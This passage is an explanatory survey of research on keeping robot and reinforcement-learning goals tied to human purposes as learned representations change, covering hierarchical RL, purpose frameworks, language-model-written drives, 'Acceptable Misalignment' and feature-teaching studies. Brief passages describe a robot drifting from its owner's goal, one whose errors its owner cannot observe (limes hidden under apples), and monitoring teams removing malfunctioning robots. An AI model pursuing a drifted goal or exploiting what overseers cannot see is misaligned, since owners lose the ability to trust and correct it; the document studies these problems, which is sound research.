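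Even with a correct reward, an agent can misjudge its plans. In *The alignment problem*, a post in the series *Intro to brain-like AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes distinguishes outer alignment, in which the reward matches what the designer wants, from inner alignment, in which the agent's estimates of its plans match the reward those plans would bring. The agent bases these estimates on learned concepts, so the estimates can go wrong when the concepts change.

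Suppose the fruit robot's owner goes away for a month. The robot keeps building features, and one of them detects fruit lying in neat rows. Neat rows had often coincided with the owner's evening button press, so the robot gives them a high value. The reward function hasn't changed, but no rewards arrive to correct the estimate. By the time the owner returns, the robot may have thrown away fruit that wouldn't fit in a row. More frequent rewards would correct such mistakes sooner, but the first irreversible mistake would still happen before any correction.

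Byrnes agrees that powerful future AI will probably consist of reinforcement learning agents. But in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he argues that researchers don't yet know, even in outline, how to make such agents follow human commands or care about human welfare. In *Reward Function Design*, he suggests that people's social and moral drives depend on innate circuits that read the brain's learned representations. A reward function designed this way could depend on the agent's thoughts as well as its actions. It would then no longer be independent of the agent's representation, so an update to the agent's latents could change what gets rewarded.

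In *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), an interview in Chinese, Sutton also suggests that agents measure their own learning progress and turn it into an internal reward, much as a baby gets bored with a toy and moves on. If the fruit robot uses this reward only to choose what to practise, the owner's reward still determines what it does with its skills. If the robot adds the two rewards together, it may leave the fruit unsorted because it has nothing more to learn from sorting.

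A fixed reward therefore solves the problem of translating a goal into new states. Someone still has to make the reward match what people want, and the agent has to keep its estimates consistent with the reward as its features change.

### Goal regions that split

Some agents have an upper level that chooses a region of the state space as a goal and a lower level that learns how to get there. *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Reachability Analysis* (Zadem, Mover and Nguyen, 2023) describes an agent called GARA that redraws these regions as it learns.

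Let Rₖ(G, G′) be the set of states the agent reaches if it starts anywhere in region G and spends k steps heading for region G′. GARA aims for regions in which, for every pair, either

Rₖ(G, G′) ⊆ G′ or Rₖ(G, G′) ∩ G′ = ∅

The rule requires that either every starting point in G leads to G′ or none does. If only some do, GARA splits G. The rule resembles bisimulation, which also groups states by where they lead, but it depends on what the lower level can currently do.

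To apply the rule, GARA trains a neural network to predict where the agent will be after k steps. A verification tool then estimates the network's predictions for a whole region. If the result lies partly inside the target, GARA divides the starting region in two and tests each part, repeating this until each part's result lies entirely inside or entirely outside the target. In one maze, an agent that starts in region G₀ and heads right may end up in either G₁ or G₂. All the states in the upper part of G₀ lead to G₁ and none in the lower part do, so GARA separates the two parts.

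Zadem and colleagues tested GARA in a U-shaped maze with a reward only at the exit. The agent steers by accelerating in one of four directions. In the run they show, GARA first marked off a region of states, those in the top-left corner with a positive velocity, as a good starting point for reaching the right half of the maze. It later divided the right half more finely, which let it focus on the exit. Over 20 runs, its success rate approached that of a similar agent with handmade regions. HIRO, which uses raw states as goals, didn't learn to solve the maze in the same time.

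Nguyen (2024), in *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks*, describes a successor called STAR, which adds a middle layer that picks nearer subgoals on the way to the chosen region. STAR also splits regions during learning, and its theory guarantees that the splitting ends after finitely many steps and limits how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. Even if an engineer waits for the splitting to end before attaching a goal to a region, a new gripper or a rearranged kitchen would change what the robot can reach, and the old boundaries might no longer satisfy the rule.

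As with QLAP's landmarks, a person's target can still apply after these splits. If the fruit robot splits the kitchen table into the part its arm can reach and the part it can't, a request to keep the fruit on the table still covers both parts, provided the software records that both came from the table. If the software stored the request as "region 7" and gave that number to the nearer part after the split, the robot would start moving fruit away from the far side, and no error would appear because region 7 still exists.

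A target that cuts across the regions, such as the sunny half of the table, is harder to express, as it was for QLAP. In the maze experiment, however, a person could specify the target directly by position and velocity and ignore the agent's regions, because GARA always defines its regions as ranges of those same variables.

### Goals in a learned latent space

A robot that sees through a camera may have no such coordinates. If its goals are whole images, the upper level has to produce a full image for the lower level to match. *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses a learned encoder f to compress each state. Every few steps, the upper level picks a goal g in the latent space. In the standard version of the method, the lower level earns a reward of −D(f(s′), g), where s′ is the new state and D measures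 distance in the latent space.

Compressing the state could make some useful behaviour impossible to ask for. Nachum and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. In the simplest case the upper level picks a goal at every step. Suppose that for every state and action, some goal makes the lower level produce almost the same probabilities for the next state, with a difference of at most ε. If no reward is larger than R_max in size, the best policy that works through goals loses at most

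2γR_max ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy overall. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, this comes to 19,800ε. No policy can lose more than 200, so the guarantee is useful only if ε is below about 0.01.

The condition depends on the effects of actions, not on the reward the agent is working for. A goal space that meets it can therefore express good behaviour for any reward on states within the same limits, including one that a person thinks of later. Abel and colleagues' bound for merged states covers only the reward the designer had in mind. In practice, Nachum and colleagues train the encoder on situations the agent has already met, so the training gives little assurance about cupboards the robot has never opened.

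Even if an encoder can express a goal, further training can change what a stored goal means. The encoder's training score depends on distances in latent space, not on the coordinates themselves. Suppose D is ordinary straight-line distance and the encoder puts "fruit in the left crate" at (3, 0) and "fruit in the bin" at (0, −3). If the whole space rotates 90 degrees anticlockwise, along with everything else that training compares with it, the crate moves to (0, 3) and the bin to (3, 0). Every distance stays the same, so the training score does too. A robot that still holds the goal (3, 0) will now put the fruit in the bin. A sudden quarter turn is unlikely, but small turns can add up, as they could for the drifting codes that Castanet and colleagues describe.

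The owner can avoid this by storing the goal outside the latent space. In 2018, Ashvin Nair, Vitchyr Pong and colleagues introduced visual reinforcement learning with imagined goals, in which a robot practises reaching latent goals that it samples itself. To give it a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result, which the encoder turns into a latent goal. If the encoder changes, an engineer can run the same picture through the new version. In the example, a picture of fruit in the left crate would now give (0, 3). The later LEXA agent also accepts pictures as goals.

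The picture still contains more than the owner meant, such as the light from the window and the exact position of each apple. The encoder determines how much each difference from the picture counts. Suppose one encoder places a sunny scene with apples in the wrong crate 4 units from the picture, and a cloudy scene with the apples sorted correctly 1 unit away. A retrained encoder could reverse these distances. The picture would be the same, but the sunny scene with missorted apples would score better than the cloudy one with correctly sorted apples. To detect this, the owner would need several pictures that show which differences matter.

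### What newer agents hold fixed

Several later systems rely less on distance in latent space. *DHP* (2025) plans with a discrete test of whether the agent can get from one state to another, and reports shorter routes and higher completion rates than earlier distance-based methods. Rotating the latent space wouldn't change whether the robot can reach the crate, although a stored code for the crate would still become outdated.

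*Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also scores subgoals by how easily the agent can reach them. Its software can express commands to the lowest level in a learned representation, but the default setting for its reported experiments turns this off, so those commands use the same coordinates as the states the agent achieves. This is a sensible engineering choice, but it means good results on long tasks provide little evidence about goals in a representation that changes.

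Another approach keeps the goal symbolic while the agent learns more about how to reach it. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the upper level holds an updatable model of symbolic states, actions, outcomes and costs. It plans a path to the final goal and passes the first intermediate goal to the lower level. If the fruit robot learned that one route to the crate was often blocked, it could change its plan without changing what "in the crate" meant, as long as the test for being in the crate stayed the same.

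*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that, for agents built on language models, an explicit format for writing subgoals doesn't by itself determine how stable the learned division into subgoals will be.

*What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) studies how an agent can choose what to keep, a choice OaK would also leave to the agent. Its agent has a slow component, the Curator, that edits a model of the task and a library of reusable parts. A fast component, the Actor, plans and acts with the current model. The Actor tests a proposed addition by trying to reach a set of probe goals. The Curator accepts the addition if its estimated value is positive and the Actor succeeds reliably. The Curator also removes parts of the library that are unreliable, redundant or useful only for a narrow task.

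This makes the library easier to carry into a new environment, but a person's objective may be one of the narrow tasks whose concepts the Curator removes. The fruit robot might need the concept "ripe" for only one request. Its owner could protect the concept by adding a probe goal that the robot can reach only by telling ripe fruit from unripe. The probe would need an independent test of ripeness, such as a person tasting the fruit, because a test based on the robot's "ripe" feature would change whenever that feature did.

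## Experiments in giving an open-ended robot a human purpose

An agent that sets its own subtasks can spend its time on skills that nobody needs, especially in open-ended learning, where a robot keeps finding new goals and skills without an assigned task. In a kitchen, such a robot might learn a little about every drawer, spoon and light switch but still handle fruit badly. Gianluca Baldassarre, Richard Duro and several other roboticists have proposed a formal framework for directing this learning. It centers on a purpose, an objective that a person states independently of any one environment. "Keep the fruit sorted" is a purpose because it applies to both a kitchen and a market stall, although the robot would have to act differently in each.

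### One kitchen, two descriptions

The framework allows a person and a robot to describe the same situation in different terms. The state is the actual condition of the kitchen. The person and the robot each observe the state and turn their observation into an encoding, a point in a space that keeps only the features relevant to one purpose. For the sorting request, the owner's encoding space might record what kind of fruit each piece is and which crate it is in, while the robot's records each piece's colour and crate.

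The owner's purpose P is a set of points in the owner's encoding space, and a utility function U_h gives each point a value. Negative values mark outcomes to avoid. An alignment map a sends each point e in the robot's encoding space to a point in the owner's. The robot then gets its utilities from the owner's:

U_r(e) = U_h(a(e))

The robot's learned version of the purpose, its mission, is the set of encodings that the map sends into P. If the owner wants apples on the left and limes on the right, the map and utilities for a single piece of fruit could be:

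| Robot's encoding | Matching human encoding | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Red, left crate | Apple, left crate | 1 |
| Red, right crate | Apple, right crate | 0 |
| Green, left crate | Lime, left crate | 0 |
| Green, right crate | Lime, right crate | 1 |

The mission also has to determine a goal in this kitchen. The robot's goal is the set of observations whose encodings belong to the mission, and its state goal is the set of states that produce those observations. The owner's purpose determines a state goal in the same way. Triangular alignment means that the two state goals are the same.

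The condition holds while the house contains only red apples and limes. Once someone brings home a green apple, the robot's state goal includes kitchens with that apple in the right crate, but the owner's doesn't. The robot's encoder, map and utilities haven't changed, so an engineer can't establish alignment by inspecting the robot alone.

The definition also misses errors the owner cannot see, because the owner's state goal depends on what the owner can observe. If a lime is hidden under the apples in the left crate, the owner sees a well-sorted crate, so this state belongs to the owner's state goal. A robot whose mission also accepted hidden limes would count as perfectly aligned.

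### Needs, missions and priorities

Designers build some of a robot's purposes, called needs, into it before anyone uses it. These include keeping the battery charged, avoiding collisions and asking users what they want. Other purposes, called missions, come later from users or from the robot itself, which may create one mission to help with another.

The framework divides the task into four sub-problems: aligning the robot's purposes with people's, arbitrating between competing purposes, grounding each purpose in goals for a particular place, and acquiring the competence to reach those goals. For alignment, the robot and the person can share an encoding space such as language, or the robot can generalise from examples of outcomes the person likes. But words are ambiguous, and examples take the person's time and may fit more than one purpose. To ground its purpose, the fruit robot must find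 the fruit and crates in this kitchen and work out which arrangements would satisfy the request.

The competence the robot needs depends on what the owner plans to ask for. An owner who just wants the fruit put away needs the robot to achieve one acceptable arrangement reliably, while one who will choose the exact arrangement later needs it to achieve as many as possible. Suppose ten arrangements are acceptable, and the robot achieves one of them 90 percent of the time and the others never. It would satisfy the first owner, but its average competence across all ten, the measure the framework uses for the second owner, is only 9 percent.

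Arbitration depends on priorities. A robot can follow a strict order, add up its utilities weighted by priority, or choose at random with a bias towards important purposes. In the random version, it picks purpose i, with priority πᵢ and current utility Uᵢ, with probability

exp(βπᵢUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βπⱼUⱼ)

where a larger β makes the choice less random. Suppose sorting has priority 10 and utility 0.5, recharging has priority 2 and utility 0.9, and β is 1. The robot will choose to recharge only about 4 percent of the time, even though its battery is low. Reducing the priority of sorting to 5 raises this to about 33 percent.

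The framework's example is a hypothetical robot with a need to recharge, at priority 2, and a mission to visit a person during the day, at priority 10. It visits so often that its battery nearly runs out, and at night it disturbs the person's sleep. The user lowers the mission's priority to 5 and gives night-time visits a negative utility. The framework's general recommendation is to settle conflicts between purposes by changing priorities, because changing a utility function also alters the ranking of outcomes within a purpose. In this case, the new priority protects the battery, but protecting the person's sleep also requires the new utility, because the original purpose left out something the user cared about.

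A robot can also adjust its own priorities. Romero, Bellas and Duro (2021), in *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*, gave a Baxter robot three drives, which are numbers that measure how urgent a need or mission is. One concerned assembling parts, another a supervisor's approval and the third energy. All three started with the same weight, and every 500 timesteps the robot could try new weights and keep them if they worked better. Halfway through the 20,000-step experiment, the robot also had to start showing its parts to the supervisor, and it adapted its weights. The order of the weights mattered more than their exact values. The robot could change how much each drive counted, but the designers had fixed which sensor reading the drive was tied to, such as an approving gesture.

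### When the robot replaces its encoding space

The alignment map works only while the robot keeps the encoding space that the map starts from, but Doncieux and colleagues consider building new spaces necessary for open-ended learning. Their framework allows a robot to create new encoding spaces for its own missions, though they acknowledge that this is difficult and suggest language as a promising general-purpose space. They give no method for rebuilding the alignment map when the robot replaces a space on which a human purpose already depends.

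It is possible to work out when a new map could preserve the old mission. Let φ be the old encoder and φ′ the new one. The new map a′ has to satisfy

a′(φ′(o)) = a(φ(o))

for every observation o. Such a map exists exactly when the new encoder never gives the same code to two observations that the old map treated differently. If the fruit robot switched from encoding colour to encoding size, a small red apple and a large lime could get the same code, and no map could then send them to different crates.

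If the new encoder keeps the necessary distinctions, an engineer can run both encoders on stored photographs and record which new codes go with which old ones. This is easier than de Blanc's task of matching two models by their structure, because each photograph links an old code to a new one. But the new map will also copy the old one's mistakes. Suppose the new encoder records shape as well as colour, so it can tell a green apple from a lime. A copy of the old map would still send both to the same crate. If no stored photograph shows a green apple, the photographs don't determine where it should go. In either case, the owner has to label some fruit before the better concepts can improve the purpose.

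Needs have the same weakness if they rely on learned features. A battery gauge will probably keep its meaning, but a need to stay away from people requires a way to detect people. Designers could freeze that detector and let the robot's other encodings change, but the detector would then never improve.

### Directing what the robot practises

Researchers have made more progress on the narrower question of how to make a robot practise skills that its user is likely to want. Several of their experiments build on H-GRAIL, an architecture for open-ended robots that combines mechanisms for discovering goals, acquiring skills and managing learning in a changing environment (Baldassarre and Santucci, 2025).

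*Autonomous Open-Ended Learning of Tasks with Non-Stationary Interdependencies* (2022) tested H-GRAIL on a Baxter robot that had to reach for buttons. A button lit up only if its preconditions held, and these changed partway through learning. H-GRAIL's upper level chose the goal on which the robot's competence was improving most. The level below received the state of the buttons and learned which subgoals to pursue first. This division lets the robot keep the goal of lighting a particular button while it relearns the steps needed to light it.

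Improvement in competence is an intrinsic signal, so it gives the robot no reason to prefer buttons that someone uses. Morelli and Santucci (2025), in *Purpose-driven Open-Ended Learning*, therefore added a bias towards goals that share features with states the user has rewarded. The robot also explores similar goals that haven't yet brought any reward. In a grid world and on a real robot, this version collected more of the rewards the user cared about than one with only intrinsic motivation, especially with many distracting goals.

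The effect of this bias depends on which features the robot uses to describe goals. Suppose the owner has rewarded the fruit robot for putting a red apple in a crate. If the robot describes goals by colour and container, putting a red ball in a crate matches on both features, while a green apple matches only on container. If it describes them by kind and container, the green apple is the better match. A robot that changed its features would therefore start practising different things, even if its owner's rewards stayed the same.

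Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, used a language model to decide what is relevant. Their system, Purpose-Directed Open-Ended Learning or POEL, extends LEXA, an agent that explores without a task and learns to recreate situations shown in pictures. LEXA trains several predictors of what its actions will do and rewards itself for finding situations where they disagree, since disagreement suggests that it still has something to learn. POEL adds these steps:

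1. Speech recognition turns a spoken purpose, such as "learn to manipulate blue objects", into text.
2. An object detector lists the objects in view and their positions.
3. A language model picks out the objects that are relevant to the purpose.
4. The robot starts with its gripper near a relevant object.
5. As it explores, it earns one extra reward when the gripper is within 15 centimetres of a relevant object and another when the object is at least 5 centimetres above its starting height. Each counts as much as LEXA's reward for disagreement.

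Cartoni and colleagues tested POEL on a simulated robot arm with two boxes and three cubes, one red, one green and one blue. After the robot had practised with either blue or green objects as its purpose, they gave it 24 goals as pictures. Six goals were arm postures, two were to reach a cube, eight were to push one, and eight were to pick one up and put it in a box. No goal involved the red cube, which served as a distraction.

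POEL did much better than LEXA on goals that involved the relevant cube. It also beat the researchers' reconstruction of ALAN, a successor to LEXA that starts the gripper near objects and seeks out changes in the environment. POEL learned to pick up the relevant cube and place it in a box, which neither of the others began to learn. It did somewhat worse than both on goals with the other cube, which would matter to an owner who later changed the purpose. All three performed similarly on postures. The researchers trained LEXA nine times but every other version only three times, so the size of POEL's advantage is uncertain.

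The language model chose the objects, but the designers decided what the robot should do with them. Being near an object and lifting it are sensible steps towards sorting fruit, but poor ones for a purpose like "be careful around the glass bowl". The language model might well list the bowl as relevant, and the robot would then earn rewards for approaching and lifting it. The purpose framework can represent outcomes to avoid by giving them negative utility, but POEL has no equivalent.

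POEL suggests one way to keep a purpose attached to changing latents. Its judgements about nearness and lifting start from object positions, which come from a detector outside LEXA's world model. Two small models learn to make these judgements so that the robot can also score imagined futures. If the latents changed, an engineer could use the same positions to retrain the small models. This would work only for objects the detector can already recognise, such as blue cubes.

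### Turning a conversation into drives

A list of relevant objects captures only a small part of what a user wants. In *From Language to Drives*, Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026) tried to capture more through conversation. One language model restates the user's request and asks questions until the user confirms that it has understood. A second turns the confirmed purpose into weighted missions. A third writes a drive function for each mission, which should be zero only when the robot has fulfilled the mission and rise smoothly as the situation gets further from it. The robot learns for itself which actions reduce its drives, and the language models never control its arm.

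For a purpose that included putting a red apple on the right side of a table, the system produced

drive = max(0, 0.5 − x_red)

where x_red is the apple's horizontal position and 0.5 is the boundary between left and right. An apple at 0.2 gives a drive of 0.3, and the drive falls to zero when the apple reaches 0.5. An engineer can read this formula and check it without knowing anything about neural networks.

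Checking each drive separately would miss a possible problem with the complete set. The set also had a similar drive for putting a green apple on the left, plus one for holding each apple. A holding drive is zero only when the gripper is holding something and is at that apple's position. The weights were 0.2 for holding the red apple, 0.4 for placing it, 0.6 for holding the green apple and 0.8 for placing it. Suppose the red apple is already at 0.8, and the robot has just carried the green one to 0.2, level with it. If the robot keeps hold of the green apple, the weighted drives add up to 0.12. If it lets go, both holding drives rise by 1 before weighting, and the total becomes 0.92. A robot that simply minimised the total would never put the last apple down. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues use the weights to indicate the order of the missions, so their architecture may avoid this.

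They tested the conversation with three purposes: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets by colour, and stacking cylinders from largest to smallest. For each purpose, they wrote 15 vague requests of the kind a non-expert might make, such as "Place the apples where they belong". They measured how similar the system's final description was to a precise one they had written by hand, on a scale where 1 is identical in meaning. The original requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Pictures of the intended result helped when the system couldn't ask questions, but conversation produced significantly higher scores with or without pictures. The system needed about 3 rounds of clarification on average with a picture and about 4.5 without one, though some cases without a picture took up to 11.

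A similarity score is a crude measure here because swapping "left" and "right" changes very little of a long description but would send every apple to the wrong side. An expert therefore also checked the missions and drives. The drives were mostly valid for the two simpler purposes, but 6 of the 15 stacking cases failed. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues traced the failures to ambiguities that remained in the descriptions after the conversation. A user had confirmed each of these descriptions, so confirmation didn't guarantee enough precision to produce working drives.

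They also noticed that rerunning the later stages produced essentially the same drives when a description was precise, but often produced different drives, some of them invalid, when it was ambiguous. They suggest that the robot could treat this variation as a reason to ask the user more questions, but they didn't build this check or measure how often it would catch an error.

The check could miss an ambiguity if the language model resolved it the same way every time. If "sort the fruit" always produced drives based on colour, the results would be consistent even if the owner wanted the fruit sorted by type. The check could also raise false alarms, because two different formulas can be zero in exactly the same situations. Comparing which outcomes satisfy each set of drives would be more informative than comparing the formulas.

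All these drives depend on fixed, named variables. The designers list the robot's perceptions and their ranges in the instructions to the language models, and x_red always refers to the position of one particular apple. If the robot rebuilt its variables, a drive could become undefined or change meaning without anyone noticing, like the engineer's rule about red blobs.

The confirmed purpose is a paragraph of ordinary language, so such a change would not affect it. An engineer could give the language models an updated list of perceptions and have them write new drives, much as Hibbard's agent searches each new model for whatever fits its original specification. The engineer could then compare the old and new drives on saved observations and ask the owner about any disagreements. The language models would need a description of each new variable that they could understand, and learned latents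 don't come with one.

The final test used a robot whose variables stayed the same. Its purpose was to put a red cylinder in a box and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. In ten runs of 50 trials each, it consistently reached the goal in three or four steps, close to the practical minimum. It also took a more direct route than a robot that only sought novelty. The drives were therefore good enough for the robot to learn from, at least for a short task that the designers' variables could fully describe.

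### Whether full alignment is possible

Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, argue that nobody will ever fully align a robot capable of open-ended learning. The co-authors include Duro and Stéphane Doncieux, who work in the field.

Van Lier and colleagues consider two ways of aligning a robot with human values. The first is to build a robot that makes its own moral choices. Nobody knows how to do this, it might require something like consciousness, and the robot could still arrive at values different from ours. The second is to give the robot a set of values to follow, which raises four difficulties. Someone has to choose the values on behalf of everyone else. A short list leaves a lot open to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts. People's values change over time. Finally, engineers may be unable to encode the values with all their exceptions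 and background assumptions. They conclude that incidents of misalignment will keep happening, and that even a closely aligned robot may learn something unacceptable.

They propose that developers should aim to make the remaining risk acceptable, and they set three conditions for this:

- **Limited:** There are credible limits to the harm the robot can do. This depends on how likely and severe the harm is, but also on who is exposed, whether the damage is reversible and whether small risks add up.
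- **Justified:** Developers can publicly defend the decision to tolerate the risk, including who bears it, who had the power to accept it and who can get protection or compensation.
- **Modifiable:** People can revise the judgement when circumstances change. Playground equipment that was once safe, for example, now sometimes burns children because summers are hotter.

If the fruit robot put a lime with the apples every week, the risk would be limited, because anyone could move it back. Putting a mouldy peach in a child's lunchbox would be more serious, even if it happened less often. The owner might accept that risk, but the child would have no say in it. This assessment would need revising if someone with a severe fruit allergy moved in.

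The case for impossibility is stronger for some robots than for others. If two people in a household want opposite arrangements, no robot can satisfy both. But the four difficulties concern the values of a whole society, so they don't show that a robot can't be aligned with one person's narrow purpose. In a kitchen with only red apples and limes, the colour rule exactly satisfies the purpose framework's definition of alignment. The difficulty of encoding values is also an engineering obstacle, which doesn't prove that alignment is impossible. *General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment* makes the broader claim that there is a structural tension between open-ended intelligence and robust alignment, and likewise recommends monitoring and adaptive governance.

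Better alignment is also one way to reduce the remaining risk, so improving alignment and making that risk acceptable are less opposed than the argument suggests. Van Lier and colleagues acknowledge that the EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the residual risk acceptable. Their main contribution is to explain what "acceptable" should mean and to propose a process for deciding it.

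The process has four stages. Developers first make the robot reliable and ensure that its appearance doesn't misrepresent its abilities. Experts then decide where it is suitable for use. Next, an organisation such as a museum or hospital introduces it gradually and removes unwanted behaviour. People can use it at home only after that, and there it may learn only within an "authorized envelope" of behaviours that proved acceptable in the earlier trials.

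All of this relies on people being able to roughly predict what the robot can and can't do. Van Lier and colleagues compare robots to animals, which don't share our values but which we can live with because their bodies, past learning and surroundings limit what they do. The comparison works well for bodies, because an arm that can't reach the cooker still can't reach it after the robot has changed its concepts. Past behaviour is a less reliable guide, because a robot that has sorted by colour for a year may start to sort by kind the next day. People have also had thousands of years to get to know dogs, but they have no such experience with a new kind of robot.

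The authorized envelope has a similar weakness. Someone has to choose the terms that define its boundaries, and van Lier and colleagues don't explain how those boundaries would constrain learning. Limits on force, speed and reach can apply directly to the motors, whatever representation the robot uses. But a rule such as "never put mouldy fruit with fresh fruit" depends on the robot's ability to recognise mould, so what the rule means could change as the robot's categories change.

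For homes, the proposal includes monitoring teams that could remove a malfunctioning robot, much as authorities deal with an aggressive dog. This works when someone notices a problem, but a robot whose goal has come to refer to something else may behave normally until it encounters an unusual piece of fruit. Van Lier and colleagues already send a robot back for further testing if its behaviour isn't predictable enough for its intended setting. Developers could also retest a robot whenever it substantially changes its representation, but they would first need a way to detect the change.

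## Studies in which people teach a robot what matters

The purpose framework maps the robot's encodings to its owner's, which works only if the robot's encodings capture every difference the owner cares about. Andreea Bobu and several other roboticists have tried having people teach robots these differences directly, before or while the robot learns a reward. In most of their experiments, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, and people care about things like whether the cup passes over a laptop.

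### What makes a representation aligned

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, define alignment as a score. Let φ_R(o_R) be the variables the robot computes from its observations, and φ_H(o_H) the variables a person uses to judge the same situation. The score is

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R)

The sum runs over all situations, F is a matrix, and dim(Φ_R) is the number of variables the robot uses. The first term measures the error in reproducing the person's variables as weighted sums of the robot's. If this error is zero, the representation is sufficient, because the robot can express any preference that depends on the person's variables. The second term adds a penalty of λ for each variable the robot uses.

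Bobu and colleagues allow only weighted sums because learning a more complicated translation could take many labels. Their test is therefore stricter than Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, under which a whole photograph counts as containing the number of apples in it. The photograph would score badly on their test because it has a huge number of variables and a weighted sum of pixels is a poor way to count apples.

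The score penalises extra variables because irrelevant features let a robot learn accidental patterns. If the laptop is silver in every demonstration, a robot that tracks colour may learn to avoid silver things. With λ = 0.1, a robot that tracks only the two variables its owner cares about scores −0.2, and one that also tracks three irrelevant ones scores −0.5. Dropping a relevant variable raises the score by 0.1 but adds an error in every situation the remaining variables can't account for. The robot then interprets people's guidance using the features it has, and may learn the wrong reward.

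Nobody can observe φ_H directly. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes the usual workaround of measuring both systems, inferring their representations and computing a score from those. Bobu and colleagues found few robotics studies that had done anything similar. In one, features that people had taught individually gave about a third of the error of raw observations, but noisy features gave about the same error.

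If a robot's latent space rotates as it keeps learning, a reward it learned earlier as weights on the old latents would be wrong. The score would not detect this, because it uses the best F for the current latents, and a new F can undo the rotation. A high score therefore means that someone could express the owner's preferences in the robot's current latents, even if the robot's stored reward is wrong.

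### How a robot misreads a push

Suppose a robot chooses the path with the lowest cost, and the only relevant feature it has is height above the table, with a cost weight of 1. Its planned path has ten points, each 0.2 metres up, so the heights add up to 2.0. The path crosses a laptop, and the owner pushes the arm aside. The push also happens to lift the arm by 5 centimetres at four of the points, which raises the total to 2.2. A standard rule for learning from such corrections is

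new weight = old weight − α × (feature total on corrected path − feature total on planned path)

With α = 2, the weight on height falls to 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. The robot now estimates that its owner cares less about height than it did before, but it will still carry coffee over the laptop.

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot first checks whether its features can explain the push. It models people as choosing a correction with probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is the correction's reward computed from the robot's features. If height explains the push poorly, the estimate of β is low. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

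The person teaches the robot a feature with "feature traces". To teach closeness to the laptop, they hold the robot's arm above the laptop and move it away until the distance seems safe. Closeness should decrease at every step, so a trace with 31 points gives 465 ordered pairs. A neural network then learns a function that fits these orderings, with values near 1 at the start of each trace and near 0 at the end.

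The robot gives the new feature a weight of zero, then updates that weight using the original push. If that push reduced total closeness from 3.6 to 0.6, the new weight is 0 − 2 × (−3.0) = 6. The software updates only the feature that changed most, so the weight on height stays at 1. The robot now keeps the cup low and goes around the laptop.

Bobu and colleagues tested this method on a physical robot arm, and the teachers were people who knew the method. In each of three tasks, the robot lacked one feature: distance to a laptop, height above the table or distance to a person. The baseline used a neural network to learn the reward from full demonstrations. The new method learned a reward closer to the true one than the baseline did at every amount of data tested, up to ten traces or demonstrations.

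Twelve people new to the method then taught the same three features with ten traces each. They dragged a simulated arm with a mouse because the pandemic prevented work with the real one. Their features were much closer in quality to the experts' than to an untrained network's. When the robot lacked only one feature, the features they taught led to a better reward than the baseline, even though the baseline used expert demonstrations on the physical arm.

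*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) tested a robot that had to learn everything from scratch, with rewards built from up to three taught features. The experts' features still beat the baseline overall, but the novices' features were too noisy to do so reliably. The awkward mouse interface may partly explain the noise. Still, a household robot would probably need to combine many features taught by novices, and the researchers told the novices in this study exactly which features to teach.

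A feature taught this way depends directly on the positions of the arm and nearby objects, so it would keep its meaning if the robot rebuilt its other features. It could fail if new perception software reported those positions differently. An engineer could then retrain it from the original camera recordings of the traces, if someone had saved them.

### Asking which behaviours are alike

People can't always name or demonstrate the features they care about. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, instead show someone three movements and ask which two are most alike. An encoder learns to place similar movements close together in a latent space. For a pair A and P that the person judged alike, and an odd one out N, the training penalty is

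max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

where d is squared distance and α is now a safety margin. If the squared distance from A is 3 to P but only 2 to N, and the margin is 1, the penalty is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. It falls to zero once the squared distance to N exceeds the one to P by at least 1. A second penalty does the same with A and P swapped.

Bobu and colleagues first used simulated people who cared about four features of an arm's movement, with each movement represented by 2,037 numbers. When trained on 100 answers, the encoder was no more useful for learning preferences than an untrained network. When trained on 1,000, it beat every baseline, including a network that learned to compress movements without human help and networks trained on people's preferences between movements. The untrained network often beat the preference-trained ones, which may have learned features that only happened to match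 the preferences in their training data.

In the user study, ten people, most with technical backgrounds, each answered 100 similarity questions, and the researchers trained one encoder on the pooled answers. Each participant then answered 100 questions about which movement they preferred in a given scenario, such as one where smoke in the kitchen made it safer to carry the cup high. The encoder's latents predicted the true features about twice as well as an untrained network's, and rewards built on them predicted new preferences more accurately. The results were almost as good for people whose similarity answers the researchers had left out of training, so one household might benefit from another's teaching.

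This study used only two features, height and distance to the laptop, and the researchers described both to participants in advance. They acknowledge that they almost "engineered" the representation they were trying to recover. The result therefore shows that people can convey features they have just been told about, which is easier than revealing features they use without thinking.

Similarity answers remain useful if a robot later changes its representation, because they concern movements rather than latents. An engineer can train a new encoder on the old answers. But the robot would also have to relearn its reward from saved preference answers, because the new latent space could be a rotated version of the old one. In the study, the encoder stayed frozen once people had taught it.

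### Asking about neglected features

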